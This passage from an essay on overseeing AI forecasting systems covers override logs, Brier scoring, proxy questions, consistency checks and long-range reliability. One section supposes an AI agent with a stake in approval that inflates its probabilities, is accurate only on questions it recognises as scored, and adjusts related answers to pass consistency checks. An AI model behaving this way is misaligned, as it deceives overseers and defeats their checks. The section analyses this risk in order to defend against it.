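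Green also describes a Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change some decisions, and that it then needs to be good enough to do so.

Even when oversight serves accountability, it needs a further justification if the overseer makes forecasts worse. In the bail study, defendants released by the average judge had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. A city might accept that increase to keep human judgment in bail hearings, but it should know the figure when it decides. The argument for accepting less accurate forecasts to keep human judgment is weaker for oil output or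 election results, because nobody has a personal claim to human consideration in them.

There are often easier ways to provide accountability. A named official can answer for the choice of system, the data and the published record. A person can decide what to do about a forecast without changing its probability. Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify using an algorithm, give evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. An override log could supply part of that evidence.

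Forecasting may also benefit the people who do it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that the process makes experts and decision-makers think through possibilities together, and cites research in which forecasting tournaments tended to reduce participants' political polarisation. Staff can get these benefits by forecasting alongside the machine, without the power to change its published forecast.

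### Predictions that cannot be scored in time

The log works only if outcomes are known while they are still useful. Some outcomes are known too late or never, and others depend on the forecast itself.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake. If the rate does not halve, the two systems will score 0.010 and 0.015, a difference that would hardly help to rank them. There may never be a clear outcome, because the country does not routinely count colds, according to the first system's explanation.

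A conditional forecast, such as "If the government imposes sanctions, will oil output fall by 10%?", can be scored only if the condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance, only about 20 of 200 such questions can be scored. A forecast that accurately predicts what follows sanctions can also mislead readers about their effect, because governments may impose them mostly in crises that would have cut output anyway.

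Some forecasts change what they predict. If a warning of a medicine shortage leads hospitals to order early, the shortage may not occur, and the forecast will score badly even though it was useful. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. An auditor who ignores these effects will reward the wrong overrides. The log should record any action that followed a forecast. The overseer can also ask for two probabilities, one if the organisation acts and one if it does not, though only the one that matches what the organisation did can be scored.

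Value judgments, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed outbreak, cannot be scored against outcomes. The organisation's leaders should make these judgments openly, without changing the forecast.

### Short-range questions and consistency checks

One partial substitute for a distant outcome is a proxy question, which resolves soon and bears on the distant one. For the 2040 forecast, a proxy might be whether a nasal spray against colds will enter a final-stage trial by the end of 2028. An invented set of probabilities shows how the two connect:

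- The system gives the trial a 30% chance.
- If the trial starts, it gives a 20% chance that colds will halve by 2040.
- If not, it gives 1.4%.

Together these imply 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 1.4%, or about 7%. In 2028, the organisation can score the 30% forecast. By scoring many such proxies, it can learn whether the system is well calibrated on medical trials and whether the system is too optimistic about new technology. It can also check whether the system updates sensibly. If the trial starts and nothing else has changed, the 2040 forecast should rise to about 20%.

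But the proxy cannot test the 20% or the 1.4%, which account for most of the difficulty. A system could predict every trial correctly and still misjudge how many people would use a daily spray for a mild illness. Proxies are most informative when they cover each step towards the distant event, including both invention and adoption.

Consistency checks need no outcomes. They test whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together:

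- If separate requests give 30% for an event and 80% against it, the total is 110%, so at least one answer is wrong by five points or more.
- An event cannot be more likely to happen by 2035 than by 2040.
- The forecasts for each branch, weighted by the chance of that branch, must add up to the overall forecast, as in the example above.
- A change of wording that leaves the meaning alone should not change the probability.

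Software can run hundreds of these checks in a day, including on conditional forecasts whose conditions may never occur. A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing shows much less, because a system that gave the 2040 question 40% and adjusted all its related answers to match would be as consistent as one that gave it 7%.

### When the AI could gain from misleading its overseer

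The discussion so far has assumed that the machine's errors are not slanted to influence decisions. That may be a poor assumption if an AI system benefits from what people do with its forecast. Suppose managers ask an AI agent how likely a project is to succeed, and the same agent will run the project if they approve it. If its training rewarded it for winning approval, it may have learned to give high probabilities.

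The Brier score discourages this only weakly. If the evidence supports 20%, reporting 50% worsens the system's expected score by 0.18, but reporting 25% worsens it by only 0.005, too little to notice. Even a large exaggeration has no penalty on a question that will never be scored.

A good record on scored questions is little protection here. Questions with near dates and clear outcomes are easy to recognise, so a system could be accurate on those and biased on the rest. Proxy questions would reveal the bias only if the system also had something to gain from biasing its answers to them. Consistency checks would catch a system that inflated one answer and left the related ones unchanged, but a capable system might inflate them all together. Its explanation might not help either, since it could contain only true statements and omit the facts that count against its answer.

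People can have the same conflict of interest. Fildes and Goodwin warn forecasters about the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing, and the usual remedy is to get the forecast from someone else. For AI, that means using a separate system with no stake in the decision, preferably from another developer, and having a person check the original sources for missing evidence. An overseer should not start an override from the forecast of a system that has a stake in the decision, because even a sceptical person may stay too close to that forecast.

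### How far a good record carries over

Even without any conflict of interest, a machine's skill at short-term forecasts may not extend to long-term ones. Forecasts of next month's oil output can draw on a long record of similar months, and the machine's developers can learn quickly from its mistakes. A forecast for 2040 has few precedents and depends on a chain of events, so small errors can accumulate.

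An organisation can look in its own records for signs that the AI's advantage over a simple baseline, such as past frequencies, shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. If the AI's score is 40% better than the baseline's one month ahead, 20% better six months ahead and 5% better a year ahead, there is little reason to trust it at ten years. If the advantage hardly shrinks, that is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the AI is reliable at long range, because the questions that matter look much further ahead than any in the record.

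This is no reason to prefer the overseer's number to the machine's, since people's long-range forecasts are equally untested. The overseer can still make an unscored forecast more useful. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on, and that decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. The overseer could therefore require each long-range forecast to include the main reasons for it, a few early signs that would change the number, and a review date. If the overseer disagrees with the machine, they can publish both forecasts, labelled as untested, so that decision-makers can see the disagreement.
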